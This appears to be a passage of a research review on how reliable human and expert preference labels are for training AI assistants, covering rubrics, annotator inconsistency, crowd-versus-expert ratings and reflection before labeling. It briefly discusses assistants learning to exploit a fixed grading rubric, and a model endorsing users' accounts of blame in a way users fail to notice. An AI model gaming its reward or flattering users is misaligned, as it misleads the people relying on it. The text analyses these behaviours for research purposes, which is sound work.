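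In Yang and colleagues' data, better answers earned more points when GPT-5.4 applied the legal rubrics, but deductions for faults canceled out the gain. Removing the deductions made GPT-5.4's scores follow the intended order much more closely, but made little difference to the lawyers' scores. Overall preferences couldn't have revealed that the deductions were the problem.

*RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing a rubric's defects before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead uses the assistant's mistakes during training to revise criteria and reweight groups of them, while trying to preserve what the original rubric was meant to require. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the assistant to learn to satisfy one fixed list. This may slow exploitation of the rubric, but it can't add criteria missing from the rubric.

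Someone has to look beyond a rubric's scores to discover a criterion it lacks. Mahmoud and colleagues found the decline in quality only because they also asked for verdicts without the rubric. A developer who checks new versions of an assistant only against the same rubric would see steady improvement and miss the decline.

Reading the rubric also doesn't show how a judge applies it. One of Zhang and colleagues' requests was for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback, and the human-written rubric made both the real player and the screenplay format essential. The AI judge recognized that neither response met the NFL requirement, but it treated that requirement as one point among five and chose a response because it met four of the five criteria. Zhang and colleagues suggest stating which criteria are essential and how much weight the others carry, which would at least make such mistakes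 easier to catch.

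## Whether a quick answer records a lasting preference

Most protocols require annotators to answer every item, whether they apply a rubric or pick the better reply. Some include an option for people without a clear preference, such as Llama 2's "negligibly better/unsure". But someone who has never thought about early-termination clauses, or has no view on how a chatbot should answer "Hello", usually has to choose an answer anyway. If the same person would have picked the other reply a week later, or in a different version of the task, the label is weak evidence of what they want.

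### Answers without opinions

Political scientists use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The best-known evidence is in Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

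Answers from four years earlier predicted people's current answers as well as those from two years earlier, though the more recent answers should have been better predictors if opinions had drifted gradually. Converse therefore proposed that one group had fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random. This model almost perfectly fitted one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electricity. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group who had really changed their minds.

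Under this model, if 13 in 20 people give the same answer twice, only 30% of people have an opinion. Those people always repeat their answer, and the other 70% repeat theirs half the time, which adds up to 65%. But the rate would also be 65% if everyone had a lasting leaning and followed it in 77% of their answers. When opinion is evenly divided, even three rounds of answers aren't enough to distinguish these two explanations.

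The interviews give some reason to prefer the first. People who had raised a topic unprompted gave much more stable answers to the question about it, so the question was clear enough for those who cared. This shows that some people's opinions are more settled than others', but not that the rest have none.

An annotator comparing two replies has an easier job than a voter asked about housing policy, because both replies are on the screen. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply Converse's idea to AI preference data. They accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, but they expect less stable preferences on questions about values, such as whether a reply is politically neutral.

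### Preferences that depend on the form of the question

People can also form a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews the evidence for this, much of it from gambling. In a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each.

| | Win | Lose |
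|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 12 chips, 11 times in 12 | 24 chips, 1 time in 12 |
| Long shot | 79 chips, 2 times in 12 | 5 chips, 10 times in 12 |

The two bets are each worth 9 chips on average. When people had to choose one, they picked each about equally often. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% asked more for the long shot, as did 87% of those who had earlier chosen the safer bet.

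A price is an amount of money, so people pricing a bet seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the odds. As this explanation predicts, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were dinners, cinema passes and the like instead of money. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding with experiments that addressed thirteen possible flaws, including weak incentives, but the reversals remained. Researchers eventually eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Annotators rarely find out that two of their answers conflict, and they are penalized for it even less often.

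Slovic also describes a choice between two road-safety programs, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked the program that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programs equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. When people choose, they seem to favor the option that is better on the most important criterion, since that is easy to justify. Filling in a figure makes them weigh how much of one thing they would give up for another. If people judge chatbot replies the same way, annotators who pick the better reply may put more weight on accuracy, for example, than annotators who score each reply from 1 to 100.

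People can also rank two items differently depending on whether they see them together or separately. In 1996 the behavioral scientist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for secondhand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 against $19. People who saw only one offered $24 for the smaller dictionary and $20 for the larger. A torn cover is easy to judge on its own, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary's count.

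Similarly, an annotator who scores only reply B to the tenant sees a warm, finished letter with nothing to remind them of the lease. Seeing reply A as well makes it easier to notice that B lacks advice about the lease. Comparison therefore helps when an important quality is hard to judge in isolation. But the tenant will see only one reply, and comparison can also draw attention to differences she would never notice, such as one reply being 20 words longer.

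Reversals like these can occur even when people answer carefully. A gambler might choose the safer bet and put the higher price on the long shot every time, so each answer would look consistent if a developer only repeated the questions. To find out whether an answer depends on the format, the developer has to ask about the same preference in a different format.

### Asking the same annotator again

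Preference datasets rarely contain repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items in two datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms*. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. The same annotator gave the two items scores at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in *PluriHarms*.

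Many of the 240 large differences aren't inconsistencies. All 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues thought one request was more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. About 106 of the large differences went in the direction they expected.

The three pairs they considered equivalent are better evidence. Annotators' two scores on these pairs were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

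Ghafouri and colleagues report two very different rates of inconsistency for PRISM. In one count, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In their appendix, 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same level of similarity were inconsistent. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, a figure that probably comes from the larger pool. They don't explain why the two counts differ, so the rate in PRISM could be anywhere from a fifth to more than half.

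In Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking example, one PRISM annotator scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The user had written "Hello" and the model had offered to help. The researchers call this a non-attitude because they can't think of a preference that would explain it. But PRISM often shows people several replies to the same message, and the researchers matched ratings only by message, reply and model, not by the other replies shown. The same greeting might score higher next to a nonsensical reply than next to a friendlier one.

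They found 44 exact repeats with scores at least 15 points apart and sorted them by likely cause into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 apparent mistakes (such as not reading the reply) and 1 real but unsettled opinion. Since they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are. They also assigned the categories themselves, partly by what the exchange was about, so it means little that they classed all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes.

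The paper's most worrying claim is that leaving out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. The appendix describes a simulation with panels of five. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 requests, which is only 11%. Panels drawn from the less consistent half differed on 11 requests. The 18.6% figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 requests, or 18.7%.

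The measure of inconsistency behind this claim is also doubtful. It compares how much an annotator's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of requests, and doesn't test whether the annotator rates the same request the same way twice. Someone who rates privacy requests from 10 to 90 can count as inconsistent even if they considered each one carefully. Li and colleagues designed the requests to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so ratings within a theme should vary. They also aimed to take about two thirds of the requests from the middle of that range, where verdicts change most easily.

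The half of annotators who counted as more consistent gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Leaving out the less consistent half would therefore raise the average harm rating, whether or not it made the data more reliable.

Li and colleagues' own results suggest that annotators have individual views. AI safety models predicted the ratings better when the researchers adapted them to individual annotators, which wouldn't work if the ratings were random. Some of the improvement may only reflect that certain people rate everything more harshly, but that is also a lasting difference between annotators.

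A cleaner test is to show people the same comparison again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this after three days and found 68% agreement. The conditions were favorable. Participants judged answers to their own past questions, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted, and the researchers had picked pairs of answers that differed substantially.

Participants picked the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it much better (74%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (59%). The researchers responded by testing their models only on the stronger preferences. With so few comparisons, the gap between 74% and 59% could be due to chance, and the overall rate of 68% could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%. Some participants may also have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

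None of these studies varied task size. They show that some preference labels are unstable, but they don't show that the same people would have given steadier answers to a larger task.

### What came before in the queue

Annotators usually do many small tasks in a row, so the tasks they have just done can influence their next answer in a way that a macro-task avoids. An annotator may reach the tenant's request straight after a medical question and a joke, while someone handling the tenant's whole problem would be thinking about one lease.

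Newell and Ruths measured this influence in *How One Microtask Affects Another* (2016). Crowd workers each wrote five labels for each of ten images. One group's first five images showed food, while the other group's showed other cultural activities, such as dance and sport. The last five images showed meals and were the same for everyone. Using only a worker's labels for these meals, a program could identify the worker's group about 76% of the time.

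If a program correctly guesses which of the two groups gave an answer with probability η, the share of the groups' answers that doesn't overlap is at least 2η − 1. This lower bound is about 51% here and was 31% in a second experiment with different images. The influence of the first five images faded but was still 12% on the fifth image after them.

Newell and Ruths compared the effect of the earlier images with that of telling workers what the research was about. Naming a supposed funder had little or no effect. Stating the research's purpose had as large an effect as the images only when workers had to repeat it back.

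People who saw food images first used more specific words for food and wrote the word "food" itself less often, perhaps because it no longer seemed worth mentioning. Similarly, an annotator who has read ten polite replies might stop giving credit for politeness and start to notice accuracy. But this is an inference from image labels, and people who label images in their own words may change their wording without changing their opinions.

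The order of tasks doesn't always affect the result. In *Chain Reactions* (2016), Cai, Iqbal and Teevan had crowd workers do small editing tasks in different orders. Starting with simpler tasks helped people get going on a harder one, but it didn't change how long they took to finish or the quality of their work.

The usual precaution is to shuffle the tasks. This stops the same early items from biasing every annotator in the same direction, but Newell and Ruths warn that it probably adds a lot of noise, because a few similar tasks will still often appear close together.

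### Whether more labels would solve the problem

Developers can average out noise of that kind, and they can average out non-attitudes too if people without an opinion really do answer at random. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators have a lasting preference and favor reply A by 28 to 12, while the other 60 choose at random. On average, A wins by 58 to 42. This result understates A's support, since 70% of the people with an opinion prefer it, but with enough annotators A will nearly always win.

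Collecting more labels doesn't help if people without an opinion share a habit, such as picking the longer reply. The same is true of hurried annotators. Suppose 100 people choose between replies A and B, and of the 40 who have an opinion, 28 prefer A and 12 prefer B. If 39 of the other 60 pick B because it is longer, B wins by 51 to 49.

The PluriHarms scores show signs of both cases. For two of the three pairs of equivalent requests, some individuals' scores were far apart, but these differences canceled out and the group's averages were almost identical. For the third pair, the two reactor requests, the averages were 80 and 65. Unless annotators saw a real difference in harm that Ghafouri and colleagues missed, the wording shifted the group's scores overall, and it would probably shift a larger group's scores in the same way.

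Ghafouri and colleagues agree that more detailed statistical models are available, which can allow for some annotators being more erratic than others or some items being harder to judge. They also accept that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference for A. But they argue that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from a preference that depends on context, and that a single noise model doesn't distinguish the two.

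This objection is more or less serious depending on what data the developer collects. With one answer per person, no model can distinguish a random answer from a firm preference. Nor can it separate a shared habit from a shared preference, the problem Xing identified with first-glance appeal. The developer has to build variation into the protocol, for example by repeating items, swapping the positions of the two replies or rewording the question. A model can then estimate how much each of these changes the answers and correct for it.

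Such corrections don't settle conflicts between formats. If an annotator picks reply A but gives reply B the higher score, the developer has to decide which answer to train on, even if a model could predict both perfectly. Slovic doubts that there is always an existing preference to recover, and favors procedures that help people build one carefully. For decisions about the environment, Slovic and two colleagues recommended breaking the question into criteria and combining the answers systematically. Their recommendation supports splitting by criteria, but in a slow and deliberate way.

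Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items to check whether answers are stable would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is too few to say much about one person. With 20 repeats, an annotator whose true rate of agreement is 68% could easily score anywhere from 48% to 88%, so the test might not distinguish them from someone who clicks at random. Pooling all 500 repeats in their example would narrow the range for the whole group to 64% to 72%. The developer could learn more from the same budget if some of the repeats asked for a choice the first time and scores the second, because an annotator can be perfectly consistent within each format and still favor one reply when choosing and another when scoring.

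## Crowd workers compared with experts

Developers who distrust quick labels from crowd workers can pay experts instead, but they usually change the task as well, so it is hard to tell why the labels differ. In WMT's 2020 evaluation of Chinese-to-English translation, crowd workers scored each text by comparing it with a reference translation in English. Professional translators later rated some of the same texts by reading the Chinese and marking errors. The crowd scored one human translation below all eight machine systems, while the professionals scored it above all eight. The two evaluations differed in who the raters were, what they saw and what they were asked.

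In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues collected the professionals' ratings and also ran two simpler protocols that help separate these changes.

### The same translations rated three ways

In the first protocol, crowd workers scored each segment from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). In the second, six professional translators used the same scale. In the third, six other professionals marked every error with its category and severity. All of them could see the whole document. The table gives some of the English-to-German results, based on 1,418 segments. Higher is better on the 0–6 scale, and lower is better for error points.

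| Translation | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Top machine system | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Weakest machine system | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The first two columns isolate the effect of the rater fairly well. Crowd workers rated the best human translation 0.20 points above the top machine system, while professionals rated it 1.21 points above, a gap six times as wide. The professionals also gave three ratings per segment instead of one, but this makes an average steadier without raising or lowering it, so it can't explain the wider gap. There were only six professionals, but the separate group that marked errors also ranked all the human translations above all the machine ones, in both language pairs. Besides skill, crowd workers and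 professionals may also differ in how much they earn and how carefully they work.

The crowd and the professionals ranked the translations in different orders. For one of the three human translations into German, linguists had paraphrased an existing translation as much as possible. Both groups of professionals ranked this paraphrase above all seven machine systems, but the crowd ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favor literal translations because these are easier to rate. If so, literalness would work like the first-glance appeal in Xing's model, and more crowd ratings would only make the wrong order look more certain. In the Chinese-to-English data, the crowd ranked a machine system first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten.

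### What marking errors adds

The third protocol follows the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework. Raters highlight up to five errors in a segment and give each a category, such as mistranslation, grammar or awkward style. A major error adds 5 penalty points and a minor one adds 1, except that minor punctuation errors add 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyze gets 25. A sentence with a major mistranslation, an awkward phrase and the wrong style of quotation mark therefore gets 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1 penalty points.

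The two groups of professionals ranked the translations in nearly the same order, so splitting the judgment by criterion did no obvious harm. It may have helped with the paraphrase, which was 69% of the way down from the best human translation to the top machine system on the 0–6 scale, but only 52% in error points. Freitag and colleagues suggest that raters who must point to an error are less likely to penalize a translation just for not being literal. They also recommend MQM for comparing systems of similar quality because it spread the systems' scores further apart. The wider spread is weaker evidence that splitting helped, since error points run from 0 to 25 and would spread the scores more anyway.

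Unlike an annotator who sees only a fragment, these translators could see the original and the whole document, so they could notice a problem before deciding which category it belonged to.

The ranking also depends on the weights given to the errors that experts mark. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and telling systems apart. They didn't ask readers how much worse a major error is than a minor one. Counting only major errors gives almost the same ranking, but the lower weight for minor punctuation errors matters more. About a fifth of the errors in the German translations were punctuation errors, and the top machine system made unusually many of them. If minor punctuation errors had counted as a full point, that system's score would have risen from 2.0 to roughly 2.6, putting it behind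 at least two of the machine systems it beat. The lower weight is reasonable because software can easily fix quotation marks and spacing.

MQM also leaves out some of what a preference label is meant to record. Raters can mark purely subjective opinions about a translation as "neutral" errors, which don't affect the score. That makes sense for measuring errors, but a developer who used the same method for chatbot replies would be discarding the annotators' taste.

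Experts also sort errors differently. Among the six who marked the German translations, one recorded 1.55 points of accuracy errors per segment while another recorded 0.82, and one barely used the category for awkward style. Their overall totals were closer, ranging from 1.69 to 2.45. The total is therefore more reliable than the breakdown by category, even though the breakdown is what makes the method attractive.

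### Where expertise matters most

In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) changed the raters but kept the question and the context the same. For each of 299 Chinese sentences, two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked translations by a human, a Microsoft system and Google's system. The raters also saw the Chinese sentences immediately before and after each one.

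On a scale calculated from these rankings, the professionals put the human translation 1.05 points above Microsoft's. The researchers put it 0.38 points above, which was not significant. The professionals put Google's translation 4.66 points below Microsoft's, and the researchers put it 3.21 points below. The researchers' gap was 69% as wide as the professionals' between Google and Microsoft, where the difference was obvious, but 37% as wide between Microsoft and the human translation, where it was subtle.

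Crowd labels seem to become less adequate as the outputs improve. Läubli and colleagues note that earlier studies supporting crowd workers used older, weaker translation systems. Their sample is tiny, though, and even the professionals didn't agree much, with a kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13 for the researchers. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers, while one of the professionals was a native English speaker, so some of the difference may come from knowledge of English rather than translation experience.

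### Two experts and two crowd workers on each pair

MultiPref, the dataset whose response times Kaufmann and colleagues studied, allows a similar comparison for AI preference data. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs of replies on the same five-point scale. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts also agreed with each other. The experts' verdict differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties as a verdict, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum because pairs on which people agree are probably easier to judge.

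Some of this difference would appear even if experts and crowd workers had identical preferences. If 82% of all annotators favored the same reply in each pair, two people picked at random would occasionally both come from the other 18%. When two such two-person panels were each unanimous, they would choose opposite replies about 9% of the time. Across the whole dataset, the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, so chance could account for much of the difference. To separate the effect of expertise from chance, a researcher would need a second panel of experts for the same items.

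Other results suggest the two groups differ somewhat. Replacing the experts' labels with the crowd's changed the six AI models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Three AI judges agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by about 4 to 7 points. The ranking of the six models stayed the same, but Jha estimates that changing the group of annotators would reorder a ranking of ten models 86% of the time.

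A reward model learns from individual labels, so differences between the labels of crowd workers and experts can affect it even when the overall ranking is stable. If the differences are random, training will average many of them out, but if they are concentrated in certain kinds of request, such as those that need specialist knowledge, the model will learn the preferences of whichever group the developer hired.

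MultiPref's experts were also not very different from its crowd, and they too could hurry through a queue of tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues report that annotators counted as experts if they had a graduate degree in the relevant field, and *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) reports that all the annotators came from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific.

Crowd workers who call themselves experts may be no more accurate than those who don't. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who said they were experts in English got 68.5% right, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't and 80.8% for local students. The paper suggests that Prolific's question about expertise didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. A developer who selects experts with a questionnaire could easily make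 the same mistake.

### How well experts agree with one another

If experts shared a single standard, one expert's label would be enough. There is some evidence of a shared standard in law. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen professors of contract law compared answers to 40 questions of the kind students ask in office hours. Some answers came from colleagues and others from two Google AI systems, and the professors didn't know which. Across 2,918 comparisons, they chose the AI answer over a colleague's about 75% of the time.

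When two or more professors judged the same pair, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions and 65% to 68% on questions about cases, doctrine and hypothetical disputes. Salinas and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a shared professional standard. The evidence is thin for most of the questions, because professors choosing at random, each with a 76% chance of picking the AI answer, would agree on 63% of pairs. The policy result is more convincing. It is also more surprising, because policy questions often have no single correct answer.

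Lawyers can score the same answer quite differently. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts scored 50 exam answers from 0 to 10, and their scores differed by an average of nearly two points. *BenGER* (2026) reports that the highest and lowest scores for the same solution to a German legal problem were an average of 23.9 raw points apart, which is comparable to several grades.

Experts sometimes disagree for an identifiable reason. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. The examiners agreed where the rubric prescribed how to grade. Where it gave no guidance on the quality of the reasoning, they split between two coherent readings, and 22 of the 26 AI judges came close to the majority's reading. A developer who chose an AI judge for its agreement with the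 examiners would therefore lose the minority's view without deciding that it was wrong.

Splitting can reduce disagreement about facts among experts. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), agreement between legal experts on correctness rose by 11% when they scored each small piece of information in an answer instead of rating the whole answer out of five. The paper attributes this to correctness leaving less room for legal interpretation than other criteria.

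Physicians disagree even when they judge only whether a reply meets one criterion in a rubric. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* found that they disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 such cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the patient's request more than doubled the odds of disagreement but explained only about 3% of the variation in it. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Experts may therefore be guessing about the user much as crowd workers do, and a developer might get more agreement by supplying the missing facts than by hiring better-qualified doctors.

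Experts can agree about which answer is better while disagreeing about what is wrong with the other one. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level compared physicians' answers to 70 questions about medicines with a chatbot's. Each preferred the physicians' answers to at least 68 of the questions, but they found factual errors in 32, 23 and 39 of the chatbot's answers respectively. Labels from a task that asked only about errors would have looked much less reliable than the preferences.

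Experts' preferences also vary with seniority. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared answers by Google's medical AI, AMIE, with those of the doctor who had written up each case. Residents preferred the AI's answer 67% of the time, fellows 55% and consultants 36%. Describing the judges only as "ophthalmologists" would hide the fact that the preferred answer depended on their seniority.

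Long answers are hard to judge, even for experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two experts agreed 58% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

### What a reliable expert label costs

When experts disagree this much, a developer needs several to judge each item, which multiplies an already high price. Senior doctors earned about $9.17 for each answer they evaluated in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, a study in Rwanda.

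The number of doctors needed depends on how reliable one doctor is. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* reports reliabilities for a single clinician of between 0.087 and 0.324 on different qualities of an answer, where 1 would be perfect. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of n raters is

R = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

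where r is the reliability of one rater. Averaging three clinicians raises 0.324 to 0.59 and 0.087 to 0.22. Reaching 0.8 would take 9 clinicians on the quality they judged most consistently and 42 on the one they judged least consistently. At $9.17 each, that is about $83 or $385 for one answer.

Those sums combine two different studies, so they aren't exact prices, but they explain why developers rarely buy expert labels in bulk. Comparing whole systems requires less precision about each item. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking takes about 950 error-marked segments per system for English to German and about 3,700 for Chinese to English, with one rating each. They also found that a fixed number of ratings gives a more reliable ranking when raters judge three consecutive sentences from each of many documents instead of longer stretches of fewer documents. That helps with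 ranking finished systems, but a reward model has to learn from the individual labels.

### What users don't notice

The best reason to pay for experts is that users can like a reply without seeing what it does. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied replies by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to people describing their troubles on Reddit. They distinguished between soothing the person, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the person's own account of who or what was to blame. The model endorsed people's accounts more and offered fewer alternative views when told to act as a friend, and did the reverse when told to act as a therapist.

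Two annotators with clinical training and 94 members of the public then judged a sample of replies. The public rated the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. When asked directly about the endorsement, they identified, by majority vote, only 18 of the 30 instances (60%) that both experts had marked.

With only 30 instances, the true rate could be from 42% to 75%. The experts also had trouble agreeing with each other about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing. The public's average rating agreed with the experts' average at 0.41. This suggests that endorsement is hard for anyone to identify, but it doesn't show that three members of the public are as good as one clinician, because averaging ratings improves agreement.

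Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found a similar pattern in 200 conversations in which one speaker shared a personal problem and the other offered support. Experts agreed with one another more than crowd workers did, but they too agreed much more on visible features than on less visible ones. The experts' kappa was 0.77 on whether a message gave practical advice and 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's experience.

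*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) covers advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. Experts considered 22 of the replies perfect, but participants' ratings of how confidently and easily they could follow a reply didn't distinguish those 22 from the rest. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports that people who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on it when it came from an AI model than when it came from lawyers. The paper warns that a decisive tone can lead clients to trust made-up facts.

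Experts and users sometimes agree. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), specialist physicians and actors playing patients both preferred AMIE to primary care doctors more often than they preferred the doctors, though about half of the comparisons were ties.

### Whether experts know what users should want

Experts may know which reply is correct, but that doesn't obviously give them authority over what users should want. A housing lawyer can tell the tenant that her lease may contain a termination clause, but has no special insight into whether she would accept a colder reply to learn this, or pay two months' rent to avoid an argument with her landlord.

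A study of messages from cancer patients shows how far expert and non-expert ratings can diverge. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, had three oncologists and 20 people with cancer rate replies by GPT-4 and by physicians, without telling them who had written each reply. The table covers replies to patients who had asked for help with a medical decision, and gives the share that each panel rated in the top two of five grades for empathy.

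| Panel | Physicians' replies | Chatbot's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | 30% | 47% |
| Patients | 70% | 17% |

Training on the oncologists' ratings would teach an assistant to write like the chatbot, while training on the patients' ratings would teach it to write less like the chatbot. The patients seem to be the better judges on this question, because a reply meant to comfort them has failed if they find it cold.

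However, there were only 20 patients, all volunteers, and they were rating other people's correspondence. The result is also unusual. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six direct comparisons, and in five of them raters considered the AI replies more empathetic. The study by Bai and colleagues is evidence that the choice of panel can reverse a label, but it is weaker evidence that patients generally find chatbots cold.

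The patients' ratings would be a poor guide to accuracy. Oncologists rated 98% of the physicians' replies and 97% of the chatbot's as fully accurate. Patients rating the same replies found 93% of the physicians' at least moderately trustworthy, but only 51% of the chatbot's. Their distrust may have reflected something real about the replies, but the gap in trust was far larger than the gap in accuracy.

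Experts disagree with one another on questions of value. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians labeled whether each option in 50 clinical cases promoted, violated or did not affect particular values. They agreed only 59% of the time, even though they were judging which values were at stake and not how much each should count.

For some questions, ordinary people's judgment is the standard. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) discusses contract studies that asked lay people and legal professionals from elite law schools the same questions. Lay people considered hidden fees unfair and thought that signers had only partly consented to them, but still expected courts to enforce them. A lawyer can better predict what a court will do, but can only guess what an ordinary customer would understand or consider fair.

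One argument for expert labels is that users often want what experts know how to judge. Readers of a translated news article want it to match the original, but most can't check, so professional translators who prefer accurate translations are acting on the readers' wishes. This is a good argument when the user's goal is clear and the expert judges only how well a reply serves it. It is weaker for the replies that Chi and colleagues studied. A person who wants to vent may know that a friend is taking their side and want exactly that. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement can be appropriate, for instance when somebody has been treated unfairly, and they didn't measure whether it left anyone worse off.

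A disagreement between experts and users therefore doesn't show by itself which label to use. If the tenant would switch to reply A on learning about the clause, the lawyer's label was closer to her considered preference than her own first choice. If she understands the clause and still wants the friendly letter, the lawyer has different priorities. Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority applies here: the lawyer can supply evidence about the letter's risks, but the tenant decides whether to accept them. When experts record only which reply is better, the label mixes their knowledge with their taste and doesn't show how much each contributed.

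## Discussion and reflection before labeling

A developer who distrusts a quick label can replace the annotator with an expert, or ask the same person again after they have had time to think or have heard from someone who disagrees.

Reflection and discussion change labels in different ways. An annotator who reflects alone can use only what is on the screen and what they already know. They may reread the friendly letter, remember that leases often have termination clauses, and switch to reply A. Someone who has never heard of such clauses could think for an hour and still pick the letter. Discussion can supply the missing fact if one participant knows it, but it also exposes people to each other's confidence and impatience, which can change their answers without giving them a reason to change.

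Suppose 30% of annotators notice the problem with the lease and choose reply A, while the rest choose B. The developer puts all the annotators into random groups of three, and every group talks until it agrees.

| What decides the group's answer | Groups that choose A |
|---|---|
| Anyone who noticed the problem convinces the others | 66% |
| The group follows whoever talks most | 30% |
| The group follows its initial majority | 22% |

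The second row assumes that talkative people are no more likely than others to notice the problem. Agreement within groups is perfect in all three cases, so the developer can't use it to work out which one happened. Three matching labels from one group are also weaker evidence than three from people who never spoke to each other, which is a good reason to store the labels from before the discussion too.

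### A second look

Asking annotators to reconsider their answers has had mixed results. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), four or five annotators answered each item in three tasks and then revised their answers. Revision improved the answers, and agreement rose in all three tasks. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) found no detectable improvement among 24 crowd workers who reconsidered their answers without new information, or among 26 who reconsidered after seeing how others had answered. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest gain. Neither study used AI preference labels.

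In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compare two responses from an AI agent, label leaks and omissions, choose the better response and explain why. They submit these answers before seeing an AI-written summary of the information in each response, so the summary can't influence their first answers. They may then revise everything. The summary contains no judgments about privacy or relevance. A developer who keeps both sets of answers can count how often the summary changed an annotator's mind. But the summary may also lead annotators to give the facts it lists more weight than, say, the response's tone.

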